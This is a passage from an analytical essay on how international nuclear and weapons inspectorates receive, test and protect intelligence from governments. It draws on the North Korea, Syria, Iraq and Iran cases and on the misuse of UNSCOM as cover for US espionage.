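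An inspectorate can get round this by using intelligence only as a lead. Prosecutors at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted American intelligence on those terms and used it to look for other evidence they could present in court. If the lead produces nothing, the inspectorate must drop the case or ask the supplier to relax its conditions.

A government can also bypass confidential channels and publish its intelligence. *Coercive Disclosure* (Riemer and Sobelman, 2019) describes how Israel, which had long guarded its intelligence closely, began to release it regularly to pressure opponents. In 2018 it displayed thousands of documents that Mossad agents had stolen from an archive in Tehran, and five months later Prime Minister Netanyahu showed the UN photographs of what he called a secret atomic warehouse. The publicity may have given the IAEA an extra reason to inspect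 the warehouse. In the same speech Netanyahu identified three sites in Beirut where he said Hizballah was converting rockets into guided missiles, and Hizballah evacuated them within days. This disrupted the work, which was a short-term success for Israel, but inspectors who wanted to know what was in the buildings would have arrived too late.

### Why a body that keeps secrets may learn more

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson explain why governments keep useful evidence to themselves. A government may want to expose a rival's violation for the "incrimination benefit", but publishing intelligence can also help others evade detection, an "adaptation cost". For example, after Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian forces went back to the sites and scattered the remains. A government facing both the benefit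 and the cost has a "disclosure dilemma". It can try to avoid the dilemma by removing the sensitive details, but others then have less reason to believe it, since states sometimes lie about their rivals.

Instead of staying silent or publishing its evidence, a government can give it only to an international body. The body's experts check the evidence against other information, and the body announces its conclusion but keeps the details secret. To do this, it needs what Carnegie and Carson call a confidentiality system, with secure storage, access for only a small group and penalties for leaks. By their count, almost half of international organisations have some confidential process for sensitive information.

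A simple inequality captures the trade-off. A government should share if

r × b > p × c

where b is the benefit if everyone believed the accusation, r is the fraction of that benefit left when the audience sees only the body's conclusion, p is the chance of a leak and c is the damage a leak would do. If the damage is five times the benefit and everybody trusts the body, the government should share as long as the chance of a leak is below 20%. If the body's word carries only half the weight of the evidence itself, that limit falls to 10%. Secrecy helps by reducing p. But if it also makes outsiders suspicious of the body, it reduces r, and some of the gain disappears. A good reputation for impartiality is therefore worth something to the intelligence services as well as to the accused.

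Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on the IAEA in an article, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), and a chapter of their book, *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020). They collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the Agency and analysed all nuclear proliferation cases. They conclude that when the IAEA protected intelligence better, governments shared more and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

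The book also distinguishes between US allies and other countries. This is a reasonable test because Washington can deal privately with an ally and has more reason to report an adversary. If better protection of secrets caused the change, the effect should be greater among the other countries. A general decline in nuclear ambitions would more likely have affected both groups.

The comparison is useful, but it cannot isolate the cause. The IAEA strengthened its protection of secrets at about the time the Cold War ended, a rival explanation that Carnegie and Carson discuss at some length. In the same few years, Iraq's programme came to light, inspectors began taking environmental samples, and the Board accepted third-party information. Any of these changes could have encouraged sharing or discouraged cheating, and several affected America's adversaries most. The measures of sharing and cheating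 are also imperfect. Researchers cannot count disclosures that stay confidential, and a count of disclosures does not show whether the information was true. A fall in suspected facilities could mean that states were building fewer or hiding them better. The Agency's experience makes the basic claim plausible, but the evidence comes from only one organisation in an unusual decade.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge two drawbacks to their remedy of keeping shared intelligence confidential. It conflicts with the aim of making international bodies more transparent, and it gives well-informed states quiet influence over who comes under scrutiny, since they can choose when to supply intelligence. A government may also have reasons for silence that confidentiality cannot remove. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicising violations can weaken a treaty by revealing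 how common cheating is, and that enforcers who understand this choose carefully which violations to expose.

### North Korea, 1992–94

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. Its first declaration listed a small reactor at Yongbyon, a very small quantity of plutonium, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a large plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. North Korea said it had extracted plutonium there once, in 1990.

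Inspectors asked to wipe surfaces in the plant and take samples of its waste, and the North Koreans agreed, although nothing yet obliged them to accept the wipes. They did not know how much a few particles could reveal. One kind of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Extraction separates the two elements, so the americium starts again from almost nothing. After t years the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is approximately

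2^(t/14.3) − 1

This comes to about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Plutonium from a single extraction should have a single age, but the samples had several, so the Agency concluded that North Korea had extracted plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of isotopes in the plutonium that North Korea presented also did not match the traces in the waste it was supposed to have left behind. Hans Blix, the Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that don't fit.

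The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The inspectors needed to examine more waste to find out, and American satellites had photographed what appeared to be two undeclared waste sites. One resembled a site the Agency knew in Iraq, which was also built to a Soviet design. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine the sites properly, and high-level talks in Vienna produced no explanation. Blix then asked for a special inspection. According to PNNL's former inspectors, the Agency had been reluctant to use this power because any state it named would come under suspicion.

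In early 1993 the Secretariat presented its evidence to the Board, which had never before heard such a case against a member. It showed the American satellite images in sequence. The waste site was visible in the early images, and in later ones the North Koreans had covered it with earth and grass and planted trees. The Board supported the request for an inspection. Hooper considers that support less important than the Board's willingness to look at the images, because the Secretariat already had the authority to ask for the inspection.

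North Korea still refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. In April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. A year later it unloaded the reactor's fuel without allowing the measurements that could have shown how much plutonium the reactor had made. The Agency suspended non-medical assistance to North Korea. As Dorn and Scott describe, the United States stepped up military exercises with South Korea and threatened an arms embargo and a ban on financial transactions, including remittances from Koreans in Japan.

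Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang, and the United States and North Korea reached a deal in October 1994. North Korea froze its nuclear activities and promised to dismantle its plutonium extraction plant in return for two nuclear power plants, oil and other materials. The IAEA monitored the freeze but never carried out the special inspection.

The inspectors' own samples exposed the false declaration, which supports the view that an inspectorate can manage without secret services. But until the Iraq inspections, only intelligence services had analysed samples particle by particle, and the inspectors did not find the waste sites by themselves. In 1993 satellite pictures of this quality came only from intelligence agencies. The IAEA now buys commercial images and could probably assemble a similar sequence itself if it knew which patch of ground to watch. It therefore needs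 secret images less than it did in 1993, but it still needs someone to suggest a location. Although the American pictures persuaded the Board, they did not get anyone into the site.

### Syria, 2007–11

The IAEA missed the reactor that Syria was building at Al Kibar, and intelligence services were slow to recognise it too. *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, in The National Interest, reports that former CIA director Michael Hayden said nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea began in the late 1990s. Analysts traced the start of construction only when they went back over old satellite images.

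In April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, took the evidence to the White House. President George W. Bush favoured exposing the reactor and threatening force unless Syria dismantled it under IAEA supervision. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, rejected this plan, and on 6 September Israeli aircraft destroyed the building. Neither government had told the IAEA's inspectors about the reactor. Syria cleared away the wreckage and built a new structure on the site.

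The United States briefed the IAEA in April 2008, a year after Dagan's visit and more than seven months after the bombing. It released much of the evidence publicly the same day, including photographs from inside the building. Mohamed ElBaradei, by then the Director General, criticised the United States for not informing the Agency in time and Israel for using force before inspectors could establish the facts.

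Inspectors reached the site in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium of a type that Syria had not declared. Syria suggested that the uranium had come from Israeli munitions, which the Agency thought unlikely. Syria then refused further visits to Al Kibar and denied access to three other places that the Agency suspected were linked to it. The Agency did not request a special inspection. In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance that June by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

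Al Kibar weakens the claim that inspectorates can do without secret services. Routine safeguards gave the Agency no reason to visit the site, and without the tip it might have learned of the reactor only after it was running, if at all. The case also weakens the argument for leaving the work to those services, because their discovery led to an air strike, after which the inspectors needed three years to reach a conclusion that they still qualified with "likely". If the inspectors had received the tip in April 2007, they could have asked to enter the building while it was still standing. Syria might well have refused, but the Board could then have considered the refusal, and satellites could have kept watching the building.

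Al Kibar also shows a limit to Carnegie and Carson's remedy. By 2007 the IAEA had been receiving confidential intelligence for well over a decade, but it received none about the reactor until after the reactor was destroyed. Fear for sources probably played some part, and the photographs became less sensitive after the attack. But a government willing to publish them in 2008 could presumably have shown them to one or two officials in Vienna in 2007. The likelier obstacle was that Israel wanted to keep the option of a surprise attack, which a request for an inspection would have spoiled, and better protection of secrets would not have removed that obstacle.

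### Intake rules for a chartered body

The IAEA and the OPCW have rules for protecting confidential information. Neither appears to have published rules for receiving tips from states, so the following are proposals. A chartered body could include them in its mandate without revealing the content of any tip.

- One named official, with a deputy, receives all intelligence from states. A government cannot then take its evidence to whichever inspector seems most sympathetic.
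- The official enters each tip in a secure register, with its date, supplier, subject and channel, and staff add what they did about it. Oral briefings go in as well.
- The supplier signs a statement of the limits on use. It specifies who may see the material, whether inspectors may use it to choose a site, and whether the Director General may describe it to the Board or to the accused state. If the supplier leaves a point blank, staff may use the tip as a lead but may not quote it.
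- The supplier states whether it is providing raw material or an assessment, and what kind of detail it has removed, without identifying the source.
- After an oral briefing or a viewing, staff write down the claims the same day and let the supplier correct the record.
- Limits on use expire on a fixed date unless the supplier renews them. The photographs of Al Kibar lost much of their sensitivity within a year, and others may do so too.

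The register matters most, because without it nobody can later establish what the inspectors knew or when they knew it. But it would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, and the body might lose a few tips from suppliers who would prefer to leave no record. It could reduce that loss by recording suppliers in code and keeping the key separately, much as hospitals do with patients in a drug trial.

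None of these rules would have got the evidence about Syria to the IAEA any sooner. A treaty could go further than the "should" in the IAEA Statute and require its parties to report evidence of a violation promptly. But this duty would be hard to enforce, because other governments would rarely know what evidence a state had withheld.

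## Testing whether the information is true

In December 1991, Hans Blix asked the IAEA's Board to let the Agency use intelligence from governments. He conceded that some governments might supply it for ulterior reasons, but he thought it would be a mistake to rely on such information unconditionally and a bigger mistake to ignore it, according to *IAEA Verification Activities*, by the Russian diplomats Maslov and Ustinov (2020). An inspectorate therefore has to find out for itself whether a tip is true, often without knowing where the supplier got it.

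### Five checks

The obvious first check is provenance, the history of an item from the person who made it to the official who handed it over. Specialists can examine the ink, seals and signatures on an original letter. An electronic file gives them much less to examine, because anyone can edit it without leaving a visible mark.

Staff can also check that the dates, job titles and reference numbers agree with one another. They can compare the material with independent sources such as trade records and satellite pictures. Engineers can judge whether a device would work as described and what else it might be for. Inspectors can visit the place and take samples, which gives them evidence that the supplier has never handled.

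Originator control interferes with some of these checks much more than others:

| Check | What it requires | What originator control can block |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The original, and the names of those who handled it | Nearly everything, since these are the details suppliers most want to protect |
| Internal consistency | A complete copy | Most of the work, if staff only hear a briefing or see extracts |
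| Independent sources | Other evidence, and knowledge of where each item came from | Proof that two sources are really separate |
| Technical plausibility | Drawings, measurements and specialists | Help from outside specialists, and detailed questions to the accused state |
| Site visit or sample | A location and access to it | Very little, unless the supplier forbids staff to act on the location |

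With a site visit, the obstacle is more often the accused state than the supplier.

The IAEA described its procedures for handling third-party information in a 2014 document, but Maslov and Ustinov complain that it set no clear limits on using such information. According to Jenkins, in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, former Agency officials Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley wrote that the Agency had no transparent process for confirming that intelligence was authentic. Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the Agency from 2001 to 2006, largely agreed with them.

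### How much a tip is worth

Suppose an inspectorate thinks there is a 5% chance that a country has a hidden site. The odds are then 1 to 19. It receives a tip of a kind that is four times likelier to arrive if the site exists than if it doesn't. To update the odds, it multiplies them by that ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the site exists ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not)

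The odds become 4 to 19, a chance of 4 in 23, or about 17%. The tip more than triples the chance of a hidden site, but the country still probably doesn't have one.

| Evidence | Odds | Chance of a site |
|---|---|---|
| No tip | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One tip | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Three independent tips | 64 to 19 | 77% |
| Three reports from one source | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| One tip, then an inspection that finds nothing | 1.2 to 19 | 6% |
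| Three independent tips, then an inspection that finds nothing | 19.2 to 19 | 50% |

Three independent reports each multiply the odds that a claim is true by four. But if one informant has talked to three services, the second and third reports add nothing, because they would have arrived whether or not he was telling the truth. An inspectorate that doesn't know who is behind the reports can't tell whether the chance that the claim is true is 17%, as it would be with one source, or 77%, as it would be with three. This is probably the most serious harm that originator control does to analysis.

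The inspection in the table would find the site 70% of the time if it existed. Inspectors would therefore find nothing 30% of the time if the site existed and every time if it didn't, so finding nothing cuts the odds that it exists to three-tenths of what they were. After one tip, this returns the estimate nearly to what it was before the tip. After three independent tips, it leaves an even chance that the site exists, and inspectors should probably go back. The arithmetic assumes that they searched the right place. If they went to the wrong building, the 70% falls to almost zero, and finding nothing should barely change the estimate.

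Finding something usually changes the estimate much more. If one innocent building in a hundred would yield suspicious traces by chance, finding them multiplies the odds of a site by 70. This would raise a 17% chance of a site, based on a single tip, to about 94%.

The ratio of four is a judgement about the supplier. If a government's interests make it twice as likely to pass on a false tip, the ratio drops to two and one tip raises the chance only to about 10%. Nobody can measure these numbers precisely, but analysts who wrote them down would at least have to state how far they trust a supplier and whether they are counting the same informant twice.

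### Iraq, 2002–03

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Blix now headed, covered chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The American and British governments were already arguing that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. Their evidence included letters about uranium, a purchase of aluminium tubes, and claims by an Iraqi defector whom German intelligence called Curveball.

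The letters purported to record a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei's statement to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, describes how IAEA staff tested them. The staff obtained correspondence from several parts of Niger's government and compared its form, format, contents and signatures with those of the letters. They also asked both governments, which denied the deal. Iraq suggested that the story might have come from an official's tour of several African countries in February 1999. The IAEA concluded that the letters were not authentic, and outside experts agreed.

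Some of the mistakes were crude. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a minister who had left office in 1989. American officials had had copies since October 2002, and a State Department analyst soon suspected a hoax. But the United States did not give the letters to the IAEA until February 2003, a week after President George W. Bush, citing the British government, told Congress that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

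In its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the IAEA called the letters forged but added that this did not prove Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

The aluminium tubes were real, but Iraq and the United States disagreed about their purpose. Iraq said it wanted the 81 mm tubes to copy a rocket it had once imported. American officials argued that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, because the high-strength metal and unusually tight tolerances seemed excessive for a cheap rocket. The IAEA assembled a team of centrifuge specialists, who reviewed design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, examined samples and interviewed Iraqi staff. Iraq had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies performed badly, and successive committees changed the specifications.

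ElBaradei reported that the tubes were unlikely to have been meant for centrifuges and that Iraq would have found it very hard to redesign them for that use. Specialists at the US Department of Energy had reached much the same view before the war, but their doubts appeared as a dissent in the main American intelligence estimate of October 2002. The IAEA contributed the rocket's paperwork, which explained the tubes' odd tolerances.

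Curveball, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, claimed to have helped build mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence passed on his claims but would not let its American counterparts question him freely. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said, and Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. In 2005, an American commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman found that virtually all the intelligence on the laboratories had come from Curveball, and that he had invented it.

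Under the rule for reports from one source, Curveball's 100 reports should have counted as one. Powell also cited other informants, but American intelligence had already labelled one of them a fabricator, and nobody had withdrawn his report. A few days after Powell's speech, UNMOVIC inspectors visited the site Curveball had described. They found a wall where he said trucks had driven in and out, and their samples showed no trace of biological agents. Curveball publicly admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

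By the time inspectors withdrew from Iraq in March 2003, the IAEA had carried out 237 inspections at about 148 locations and found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. It said it could have given credible assurance after two or three more months, though with some uncertainty. UNMOVIC had conducted 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found no revived chemical or biological programme, but it found that Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the permitted range of 150 km and supervised the destruction of about 70.

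Blix still would not declare Iraq free of banned weapons, because Iraq could not document that it had destroyed all the anthrax and nerve agent it once held. He also warned the Security Council not to assume that these stocks existed just because Iraq could not account for them. Both sides could therefore claim his support.

Intelligence from governments helped the inspectors less than they had hoped. The IAEA repeatedly asked states for information it could act on. They supplied more towards the end, but it was still limited. Blix said in June 2003 that UNMOVIC had visited many sites suggested by intelligence services and had found something at only three of them, and none of it was connected with weapons of mass destruction.

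After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group, which had over a thousand people and could go anywhere in the country. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. The group found only a small number of old chemical munitions and no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It judged that the rocket programme best explained the tubes. Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended, which inspectors could not have learned by inspecting buildings.

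The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the evidence did not support most of the main judgements in the October 2002 estimate. Robb and Silberman said the intelligence services were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found serious weaknesses in several of the human sources. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty the intelligence did not justify.

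Butler considered the government's claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "well-founded", because it rested on intelligence other than the forged letters. The Survey Group found no supporting evidence, which makes his conclusion doubtful, but an approach to a supplier may leave few traces. The IAEA had recognised that exposing one forged document does not disprove a claim supported by separate evidence.

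### Iran and the "alleged studies"

The Iranian papers were harder to test. In 2005 the IAEA learned of more than a thousand pages of reports, letters, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings that one member state had provided. They described work in Iran on "green salt" (uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used to make uranium metal or feed for enrichment), high explosives, and a redesigned warhead chamber for the Shahab-3 missile. The IAEA called this material the "alleged studies" documentation.

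Nobody outside the services that supplied the papers could say with confidence where they came from. The first American account was that they came from the laptop of an Iranian who took part in the work, but an unnamed official told Common Dreams (2009) that the United States had since backed away from that account. According to a later account, German intelligence had recruited an Iranian whose wife smuggled the files out. According to Jenkins, the journalist Gareth Porter reported that a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exiled opposition group, had given them to German intelligence.

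Jenkins thought some doubt was justified because an opposition group would have a motive to fabricate, though he acknowledged that there was no proof of forgery. Much of the published case for forgery comes from Porter, so it calls for the same caution that an inspectorate should apply to several reports from one informant.

#### How the Agency judged them

In an annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), the Agency explained why it found the information about Iran "overall, credible". Staff had met several times with the state that supplied the papers, questioned it about its forensic tests and asked for more detail on the underlying sources. They compared the papers with procurement, travel and financial records and other material from more than ten states, and with the Agency's own satellite images and interviews. The names, dates and technical details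 broadly agreed. Iran had also confirmed that some of the people, places and organisations in the papers were real.

These reasons are not equally strong. Real names are weak evidence, because a competent forger would use them too. Agreement among more than ten states would be strong evidence if each had its own sources. The Agency described them as independent, but friendly intelligence services exchange information under rules that hide its origin, so an outsider cannot tell how many separate sources there were. The Agency also argued that the papers were too extensive and complex to be a likely forgery. This argument is persuasive against a lone forger but less so against a government with time, money and its own weapons engineers.

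The evidence the Agency gathered itself was better. A member state claimed that a foreign weapons specialist had helped Iran with high-explosive experiments. Agency staff read his publications, met him and confirmed by three separate routes that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. They did not establish what he had worked on. He was ostensibly there to help Iran make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives, and he also lectured on explosion physics.

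Staff and experts from states that had not supplied the warhead drawings compared the chamber's features with what chemical, biological, conventional and other payloads would need, and concluded that only a nuclear payload fitted. Iran accepted in May 2008 that if the information were true, it would amount to a nuclear weapons programme. Staff could tell from the comparison what the drawings described, but not whether Iranian engineers had drawn them.

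Critics thought the Agency had been stricter with the letters about Niger. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) pointed out that the Iranian papers lacked the expected security markings and seals, and that form and format had been decisive in the Niger case. The comparison is only partly fair, because Niger's government had given the Agency genuine letters to compare, while the Iranian military controlled the equivalent files. Missing seals also mean less on electronic copies, because someone may have removed them to protect a source. But a forger could offer the same explanation, so the missing seals don't settle whether the documents are genuine.

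#### Iran's objection

Iran argued that it could not disprove documents it had never properly seen. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Iran had viewed electronic versions but received no copies, and that it asked for originals. ElBaradei told the Board in his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that the Agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies. Whether or not Iran had a right to see the evidence, conditions set by a supplier of the information had blocked a check that Iran was better placed than anyone to perform.

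The Agency replied that Iran could still help. It had asked Iran to identify which parts of the papers were correct and which Iran believed were fabricated, and to provide people and documents in support. It also asked for the originals of letters and contracts involving Kimia Maadan, an Iranian company named in the papers, though it could not give Iran even copies. Iran sent a 117-page response in 2008, but the Agency found that it dealt mainly with form and format and contained little on the substance.

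Amano later answered the broader complaint about foreign intelligence. The International Crisis Group quotes him as saying that the Agency "does not take any information at face value" and that it reviewed all of it rigorously to reach an independent assessment. The 2011 annex gives some support to this, but outsiders could not repeat the tests because they didn't have the papers either.

#### Parchin

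The 2005 inspections of Iran's military complex at Parchin show how an inspection can fail. A member state had told the Agency in the early 2000s that Iran was testing high explosives there, possibly with nuclear material. Inspectors chose several areas from satellite images and visited twice in 2005 without finding anything relevant. The Agency later received information that a building at Parchin held a large steel chamber for containing explosions. That building was not in any of the areas inspectors had visited, so the two visits provided almost no evidence about the chamber.

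Some doubted that the chamber existed. Kelley, a former American weapons scientist who had led IAEA teams in Iraq, told Global Issues (*History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery*, 2014) it was implausible that the chamber had been installed by March 2000, because its designer was reportedly still working on it that year. He also thought the experiments in question did not need such a chamber. Satellite pictures of the building were consistent with the claim but could not show what was inside.

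Agency officials entered the building in September 2015, after Iran had spent more than three years altering the site, and saw no chamber. Samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The Agency concluded that its evidence did not support Iran's account of the building's purpose, and that the alterations had seriously undermined its ability to verify.

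#### The 2015 assessment

The United States and five other powers reached a nuclear agreement with Iran in July 2015. The same day, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) signed a separate plan to settle the outstanding questions about Iran's nuclear programme by the end of the year. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear weapon. Some activities took place later, but not as part of a coordinated effort. According to The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills, and the IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

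The Agency's position had changed since 2011, when it thought some of the work might still be continuing. It had also followed up other suspicions and dropped one. In 2011 inspectors had measured 19.8 kg less natural uranium at a Tehran laboratory than the 270.7 kg the operator had declared. The Agency re-examined the discrepancy and decided that it was within the uncertainties of the accounts and measurements.

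The Agency judged the process for making green salt to be technically flawed and worse than what Iran's declared nuclear industry already had. People who believed the information could explain the flaws as the work of a secret team cut off from the country's best chemists. Sceptics might question why Iran would design an inferior process for its most important project, and attribute the flaws to an outside forger. The Agency did not say which explanation it preferred.

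### The Tehran archive and Turquzabad

In January 2018, Mossad agents stole about 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs of nuclear files from Tehran. The archive suggests that Iran had designed a weapon by 2003 and planned to build five warheads, according to FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019). FDD is an American think tank that opposed the 2015 agreement, but its paper also cites researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, who concluded that the archive showed a more advanced programme than anyone outside Iran had known of, and that the Agency's 2015 assessment "was not correct".

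If the archive is genuine, it strongly supports the alleged studies, because it describes the Amad Plan, a weapons project whose existence Iran had denied to the Agency. American and British intelligence officials judged the files genuine, while Iran called them fabricated. Agreement between the two collections could not convince someone who believed that Israel had forged the earlier papers, because that person would expect a second forgery to match the first. An endorsement from Israel's allies could not convince them either. A more independent test was to inspect places that Israel had identified.

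In September 2018, Netanyahu told the UN about a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district and claimed that Iran had just removed 15 kg of radioactive material from it. Satellite images suggest that Iran had been clearing the site since that summer. The IAEA took samples there in February 2019 and found chemically processed particles of natural uranium. Further analysis found some particles with a mixture of isotopes that does not occur in nature. Iran had never declared any nuclear material at the warehouse, and the IAEA found its explanations technically not credible.

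Inspectors also took samples at two other undeclared places, near Varamin and Marivan, in August and September 2020, after Iran had refused access for months. The samples from both places contained processed uranium. In May 2025 the Agency concluded that Varamin and Turquzabad were connected with an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. Turquzabad had held material and equipment left over from that programme. The Board found Iran non-compliant in June.

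The particles prove that undeclared uranium had been at Turquzabad, which makes Israel's tip about the warehouse much more credible. They do not confirm the figure of 15 kg, which nobody could check once the containers had gone. They do not authenticate any particular page of the archive or the alleged studies, though they make wholesale forgery harder to believe. An inspectorate could record how accurate each supplier's tips are on each subject, and use that record to choose the ratio in the probability calculation. Israel's tips on Iranian sites would now score well, while the tips that UNMOVIC received about Iraq would score very badly.

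### Better analysts or better placed

There is little evidence that international inspectors are better analysts than secret services, though the record of Iraq has encouraged that belief. State Department and Energy Department analysts had doubted the letters and the tubes before the IAEA reported. They lost the argument inside their own government, which failed mostly in how it weighed competing views. Blix admitted in his memoir *Disarming Iraq* that before the war he had a gut feeling that Iraq was still hiding banned weapons. He was wrong, but he kept the feeling to himself and reported what his inspectors had found.

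The IAEA did not clearly do better on Iran either. American intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, and the Agency came to broadly the same view eight years later. If the Harvard group is right, the Agency also underestimated how far the programme had got. Its many nuclear specialists could not reliably judge the papers from Vienna.

Inspectors had a clear advantage over intelligence services because they could ask for evidence and visit sites. Niger gave the IAEA genuine letters to compare, and Iraq handed over the minutes of its rocket committees, which satellite imagery could not have provided. Inspectors could also test the air, swab a wall or find that the wall would have blocked a truck. When they lost that access, or used it in the wrong place, as at Parchin in 2005, they relied on much the same material as the intelligence services.

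The IAEA's analysts may also have been less committed to a particular answer. The IAEA had no war to justify in March 2003, and its staff could report that the letters were forged without contradicting their own president. That would be a reason to prefer an inspectorate's judgement even where its analysts are no cleverer. But the IAEA was under pressure in 2015, when an unfavourable assessment might have endangered an agreement that many of its members wanted. Some critics suspect that it trusted intelligence too readily in 2011, while critics on the other side suspect that it closed the file too readily in 2015. Neither suspicion can be tested without the underlying papers.

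## Keeping the inspectorate independent of its suppliers

Accepting a tip can harm an inspectorate even when the tip is true. Secret services that help with inspections may use them as cover for their own spying. They may pass on tips only about countries they distrust, so that inspectors rarely look anywhere else. They may leak confidential material when publicity suits them. Better analysis doesn't solve these problems, because they come from the supplier's motives and not from errors in the information.

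### How UNSCOM became a cover for spying

UNSCOM, the commission that the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq, borrowed most of its staff from governments, which kept paying them. This caused trouble on an early inspection, when American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington until UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, stopped them.

The inspectors also relied on governments to tell them where to look. Their successes depended on tips from defectors, satellite photographs and similar leads, and by June 1992 they were running out of leads, according to the Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992). As Iraq continued to evade them, the United States provided photographs from U-2 aircraft as well as radio scanners, with which inspectors in Baghdad could listen to the radios and mobile phones of the Iraqi security units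 that hid the weapons. British and Israeli analysts helped them interpret what they heard, according to a press report that Global Policy Forum reprinted.

UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation, code-named Shake the Tree. But the same Iraqi units protected Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts were also useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him. The United States gave UNSCOM the parts that concerned weapons and kept the rest, as Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reported in early 1999. American officials blamed Iraq for giving both jobs to the same people.

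A second operation spied on the Iraqi army and had nothing to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM had video cameras at arms installations and research facilities, eventually more than 300 of them, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a series of relay stations. Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, revealed that the American technicians who installed and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi army communications, which travelled between hilltops in narrow microwave beams that aircraft and satellites could not easily pick up.

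By all the accounts Gellman gathered, UNSCOM neither authorised this interception nor benefited from it. The engineer in charge told UNSCOM so little about his work that its director of operations, an American colonel, clashed with him repeatedly, and Washington eventually recalled the colonel. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not interfere, but it did not tell Ekeus or his Australian successor, Richard Butler. One official explained that the United States wanted its own access to Iraqi communications and did not want to rely on a multinational body that might stop operating. Officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections but thought discovery unlikely.

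Gellman's account relies on documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus found it hard to believe, because the relay stations stood in the open and Iraqi technicians were always taking them apart. Butler told associates that if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Government spokesmen had seemed to deny in January that the United States had put covert agents on UN teams, but they declined to repeat any categorical denial. The account is probably right in outline.

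The United States was secretive even with Britain, its closest ally. In 1997 British intelligence intercepted a message from an Iranian agent who suspected that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. The British asked the US National Security Agency for an explanation and, according to Gellman's sources, did not get one.

### The end of UNSCOM

Accusations of American interference in UNSCOM were already circulating in 1998. On 6 January 1999, Gellman (1999) reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had evidence he considered convincing that inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine Iraq's government. Other reports that day claimed the intelligence had also helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes the previous month. Within days the Clinton administration confirmed the scanner operation and defended it as help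 that UNSCOM had requested. News of the hidden antennas followed in March.

The inspections had already ended when these revelations came out. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, and UNSCOM left Baghdad in December, immediately before the air strikes. The Security Council was also divided over sanctions. Russia, France and China wanted to lift them, while the United States and Britain wanted to keep them until Iraq had fully disarmed. The revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition.

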